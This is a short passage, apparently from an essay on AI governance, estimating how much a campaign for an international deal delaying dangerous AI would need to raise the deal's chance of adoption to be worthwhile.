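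A small campaign is unlikely to change the odds that much. But if the same people campaigned for a deal that held back dangerous AI until year 13, again with a pass-through of 0.4, they would need to raise the deal's chance of adoption by only about three percentage points.
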